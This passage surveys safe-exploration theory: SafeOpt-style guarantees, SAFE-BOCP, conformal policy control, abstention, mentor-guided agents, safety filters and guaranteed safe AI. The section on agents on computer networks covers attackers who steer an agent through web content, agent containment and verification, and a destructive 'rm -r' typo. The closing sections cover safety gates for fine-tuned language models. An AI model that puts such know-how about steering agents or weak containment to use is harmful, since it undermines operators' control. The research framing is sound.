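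Theorem 1 for SOOPER requires a calibrated model, but the model need not be a Gaussian process. Much of the gap between theory and experiment therefore depends on whether the ensemble's band contains the real system. A team can check this by recording how often the real next state falls outside the band, allowing for noise, particularly when the learner first enters a new region. If this happens often and the run still stays safe, the likely reason is a task that tolerates errors or a very cautious prior policy.

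## Guarantees that do not rest on smoothness

Engineers have no known way to derive a norm bound, as Fiedler and colleagues concluded, so some methods assume little about the shape of the safety function. These methods either give weaker guarantees or rely on something else, such as a supervisor, a harmless way to stop, or a complete description of the danger.

### Adjusting caution after violations

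In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) keep SafeOpt's Gaussian process but don't assume its confidence band is valid. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, widens the band after an unsafe trial and narrows it after safe ones. The idea comes from online conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's error limits according to how often they have failed so far.

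The user picks the number of trials T and the share α of them that may be unsafe. The algorithm keeps a running score Δ and updates it after every trial:

new Δ = old Δ + η · (e − a)

Here e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η is a step size, and a is a target rate slightly below α. The score Δ sets the scaling factor β. If Δ is 0 or less, β is 0. If Δ is between 0 and 1, β is the number of standard deviations that would contain a Gaussian variable with probability Δ. If Δ is 1 or more, β is infinite and the algorithm may use only its seed set.

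With T = 50, α = 0.3, η = 2 and Δ starting at 0, the paper's formula gives a = 0.276, so an unsafe trial adds 1.45 to Δ and a safe trial subtracts 0.55. If the first trial is unsafe, the next must come from the seed set. If that trial and the ones after it are safe, β is 1.6, then 0.45, then 0 again. At β = 0, the algorithm accepts every setting whose predicted value clears the threshold, however uncertain the prediction.

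The proof needs only this bookkeeping. An unsafe trial can happen only while Δ is below 1, because the seed set is safe. Let N be the total number of unsafe trials and Δ₁ the starting score. Just before the last unsafe trial, there had been N − 1 others in at most T − 1 trials, so

Δ₁ + η · (N − 1 − a(T − 1)) < 1

Substituting the formula for a into this gives N < αT, so at most 14 of the 50 trials in the example can be unsafe. As with LoSBO, the limit does not involve δ, and it holds even if f is discontinuous or the model's predictions are useless. It does require that the seed set stays safe and that the learner observes every violation.

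If measurements are noisy, SAFE-BOCP counts a trial as unsafe unless its reading clears the threshold by a margin. To set the margin, the user must know how often large errors occur or have samples of the noise. For 25 trials, 90 per cent reliability and Gaussian noise, the margin is 2.6 standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues compared SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP on functions of one input, with noiseless safety readings. When the length scale was three times too long, SafeOpt's share of unsafe trials was above 30 per cent for a large part of the run. SAFE-BOCP stayed below its limit of 30 per cent and reached 97.5 per cent of the best value, against 94.5 per cent for SafeOpt. When the kernel and the norm bound were right, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83 per cent of the best value in 20 trials. SAFE-BOCP, which was allowed to violate safety in a tenth of its trials, reached 84.5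 per cent.

The permitted rate α cannot be zero, because the proof requires a to be nonnegative, which means αT must be at least 1 + (1 − Δ₁)/η. The guarantee therefore always allows at least one unsafe trial. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every α above zero, but with α = 0.01 and 50 trials, a single violation exceeds the limit.

Avery and colleagues build on this method and give the example of a blood pressure trial that tolerates a violation rate of 1 per cent. With η = 2 and a starting score of 0, the theorem applies only if the trial has at least 150 patients. With 1,000 patients, the guarantee allows almost ten to do unacceptably worse than they would under standard care.

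Limiting the rate of unsafe trials makes sense for film recommendations, one of the applications Zhang and colleagues tested, where an unsafe trial is a film the user dislikes. It is unsuitable when a single failure is irreversible, because the algorithm becomes cautious only after a violation.

### Staying close to a safe policy

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a new policy may depart from a safe one by capping the ratio of the new policy's probability for each action to the safe policy's. Suppose the safe policy picks action A 98 per cent of the time and action B 2 per cent, while the new policy picks each half the time. With a cap of 5, the weight of B falls from 0.5 to 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. After rescaling, the combined policy picks A 83 per cent of the time and B 17 per cent.

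To choose the cap, the algorithm reweights outcomes recorded under the safe policy. Each recorded outcome of B now counts 0.167 / 0.02, or about eight times. The algorithm raises the cap step by step and stops before the estimated risk, plus an allowance for one worst-case outcome, exceeds the user's limit α. For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε

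where ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one data point is replaced by another.

This guarantee needs no smoothness because the algorithm judges each action by past outcomes of that same action. The algorithm also cannot discover actions that the safe policy never takes. If the safe policy never picks B, the cap keeps B's probability at zero, which is consistent with the impossibility argument for two actions.

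The method requires a safe policy whose expected loss is at most α, exact action probabilities, and a stable mix of situations. The guarantee holds on average over situations and data, and Prinster and colleagues note that it is less informative about a particular action in a particular situation.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a test problem that imitates biological molecule design. Without a limit α on the failure rate, more than 80 per cent of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. Moderate limits, with α above 0.6, slightly improved the final result because the model wasted fewer evaluations. Allowing 60 per cent of proposals to fail makes sense only because these failures waste nothing but computing time.

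### Declining to act

A learner can also refuse to act in unfamiliar situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that sees an input x of n numbers in each round and then commits or abstains. Committing means following an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information. The policy does well at x = 0, which represents familiar conditions, and inputs farther from 0 are less familiar.

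This model still assumes smoothness, but across similar situations instead of similar settings. The reward for committing may change by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

Two impossibility results show when the agent must abstain. In the first, the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖, and distant inputs are so common that the average distance from the origin is infinite. An agent that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret. In the second, every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds. If the reward for committing is 1, always abstaining gives a total regret of T. If the reward is 1 − LT, a single commitment gives a regret of almost T when L = 1. No algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than T in both cases.

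Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever x is further than about ln T from 0. It divides the region inside this radius into small cubes and commits in each cube until evidence shows that this is harmful. It is therefore less cautious there than SafeOpt, which requires evidence of safety first. With L = 2 and T = 1,000 rounds, the radius is about 6.9, and a single commitment can lead to a loss of almost 14. The algorithm allows such losses, treating them as bad but not catastrophic.

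For inputs drawn independently from one distribution, the expected regret grows at most like

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ describes the noise. The second term is the cost of abstaining on distant inputs. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. Ignoring constants, the first term falls below T after about 24 million rounds for one input and 10²⁰ rounds for two.

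The agent must also know L, and abstaining must be harmless. A parked robot can usually stay where it is, but a car on a motorway or a surgical robot in the middle of an operation cannot simply stop.

### Asking a mentor

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) makes a more general case against unsupervised exploration. It concerns agents that eventually act optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. This standard is weak in one respect, because it compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. An agent stuck in a trap meets the standard, since no other policy would do better there.

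Even so, such an agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it has pressed a button nine times with poor results and then stops. Some environment matches everything it has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the tenth press. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to press again. The same argument applies after every later press, so the agent never stops for good.

If each press destroys the agent with probability 0.001, its chance of surviving 3,000 presses is 5 per cent, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. The theorem assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either ends up destroyed or loses the ability to bring its destruction about, which the paper calls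 incapacitation.

The result applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. It does not apply to SafeOpt, whose slope limit and norm bound rule out most functions before the first trial. It also does not apply to agents that give up on optimality. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example in which an agent that maximizes expected reward under its beliefs stops exploring after one failure because another attempt is no longer worthwhile, and they find this reasonable.

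Their own proposal, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more the agent expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to hand over control. The agent starts with a finite amount to learn, so it cannot keep expecting to learn a lot. If distant rewards count for little, the probability of handing over therefore falls to zero, and the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's.

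Mentee was tested on a 10 by 10 grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor had the traps' locations but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee used the mentor's help in about 7 per cent of steps and did better than the mentor and three agents that explored on their own.

The theorems assume that the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers, and safe exploration also requires a mentor who avoids disaster. They do not guarantee that the agent is safe overall. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may generalize badly and destroy itself while acting on its own.

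*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) addresses this second danger more directly. In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving is the product of these probabilities over all steps. The paper therefore aims to make the total shortfall against the mentor, not just the average per step, shrink towards zero. The agent acts alone only in states close to ones it has already asked about, which again assumes that nearby states require similar actions.

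### What a perfect safety filter assumes

A safety filter checks every action a learner proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of failure states that the system must never enter, then takes the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in this largest set. A perfect filter lets every safe action through and replaces every other action with a safe one.

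The theorem has three parts. If training starts inside the set, no learner ever fails, whatever actions it proposes. A learning algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it. The policy it finds, run through the same filter, can come as close as desired to the best policy that never fails. This works because the filter becomes part of the environment, which makes every action safe while keeping every safe policy available.

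The result does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because someone must have solved the safety problem before learning begins. Suppose a cart approaches a wall at 2 metres per second. If its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 1 metre to stop, so a perfect filter brakes 1 metre from the wall. If the brakes are actually only three quarters as strong, the cart needs 1.33 metres and hits the wall. If the designer assumes the weaker brakes but the cart has the stronger ones, the filter is safe but forbids some safe actions that the best policy may need.

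The theorem also requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero. With Gaussian disturbances, every action has a tiny chance of ending in failure, so the set of safe states is empty and the theorem does not apply. The designer therefore has to know a firm limit on the size of the disturbances.

Oh and colleagues note that exact methods for computing a filter do not scale beyond about six continuous state dimensions. Their two simulated car-driving tasks had more than 40, so they trained neural networks to estimate which states are safe and to provide a fallback policy. A filter that used the learned safety estimates reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

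A second filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car reached a safe stop. It had no violations in either task over five seeds, and the learned policies scored at least as well as those of standard methods. The violation counts cover the training of the driving policy, not the earlier training of the filter. This filter also needs a simulator that predicts the car's motion correctly, which is easy to achieve when the car is simulated.

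### Agents on computer networks

The five premises behind SafeOpt's proof are a poor fit for an AI agent that runs commands, changes settings and sends messages on a computer network.

The slope limit requires a distance between actions, but commands that look almost identical can have very different effects. On many computers, "rm -r ~/old" deletes one folder, while "rm -r ~ /old", with one extra space, deletes the user's entire home directory. Measuring distance by the effects of commands would avoid this, but the agent would have to know the effects before running them. The same command can also be harmless on a test server and disastrous on a live one. Checking every command individually is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 fragments.

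A useful confidence band needs measurements of how close an action came to causing harm. Disk use and spending provide these, but a password is either secret or public, so an agent may run 1,000 harmless commands without learning anything about how close any of them came to exposing it. The harm may also appear months later, when someone uses the password.

The noise premise requires errors that average to zero. An attacker who controls a web page can make all the errors point in the same direction by choosing what the agent reads there. The network also changes as people install updates, other programs act on it, and the agent runs its own commands. An operator can restore a server from a backup but cannot recall a message that someone has read.

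The safe seed is the easiest assumption to meet, because the agent can start by taking no action or by reading files in a closed test system. But without a usable distance or kernel, knowing that these actions are safe does not certify any others. The theory still applies to a few numerical settings around the agent, such as a limit on requests per minute, if their effects are smooth and measurable.

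Some of the alternatives fit an agent on a network better. Such an agent can often stop and ask a person, which a falling drone cannot do. But it must recognize when a situation is unfamiliar, and the available theorems use distance to judge this. Permission systems act as safety filters, but very imperfect ones, because they check the command but not all of its consequences.

Operators can also restrict what an agent can reach, for example by cutting off its internet access. This reduces exposure but proves nothing about the agent's behaviour. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes proving that the software between an agent and the outside world enforces its safety rules whatever the AI outputs. Such a proof could show that an agent never writes outside one folder, but not that a message it is allowed to send is harmless.

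### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal, "guaranteed safe AI" by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), combines three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may bound the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out.

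*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several research programmes with this aim. One would turn parts of what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that a computer can verify. Verified code may cover only part of what the network can do, just as a physicist, in the document's example, could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognizes their mother the way they do. Another programme would build large systems from small verified components.

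The main objection is that the world model can be hard to build. A proof about a drone can use the laws of motion, but a proof that an agent's messages will do no harm needs a model of the people who read them. *The Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees are still difficult to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn verifiable models as they act and correct those models when they are wrong. But if an agent discovers an error by taking a harmful action, the safe exploration problem remains.

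The specification can also be wrong. A rule against deleting files does not stop an agent from overwriting them. Such a proof therefore offers "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety as long as the model and the specification are right. SafeOpt's theorem also depends on assumptions, but these are a few numbers and conditions, while a world model for an open-ended agent could contain millions of statements that someone has to check.

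One recent attempt to apply proofs to language models again relies on smoothness. It measures distance between settings of the neural network's weights, since there is no agreed distance between an agent's commands. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, starts from weights that pass a safety test with margin m. If the test result changes by at most L per unit of distance, SafeOpt's rule certifies all weights in a ball of radius m/L around the starting weights. The system can then move to new weights within this ball, run the test again and certify a new ball around them.

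Scrivens calculated provable values of L for small simulated controllers. The certified radius was 0.009 for a controller with 84 weights and 0.00003 for one with 17,408, so the larger controller could change far less before it needed a new test.

Scrivens also fine-tuned a language model with 7.6 billion parameters by training about 1.3 million additional weights. No proven L was available, so the method used an estimate multiplied by five. It detected no safety violations in 200 steps, during which the weights moved 234 times the radius of a single ball. But the guarantee holds only if the estimate is high enough, and "safe" meant passing a particular set of test prompts. When Scrivens expanded the test to 50 prompts, the larger test detected 20 violations that the smaller one had missed.
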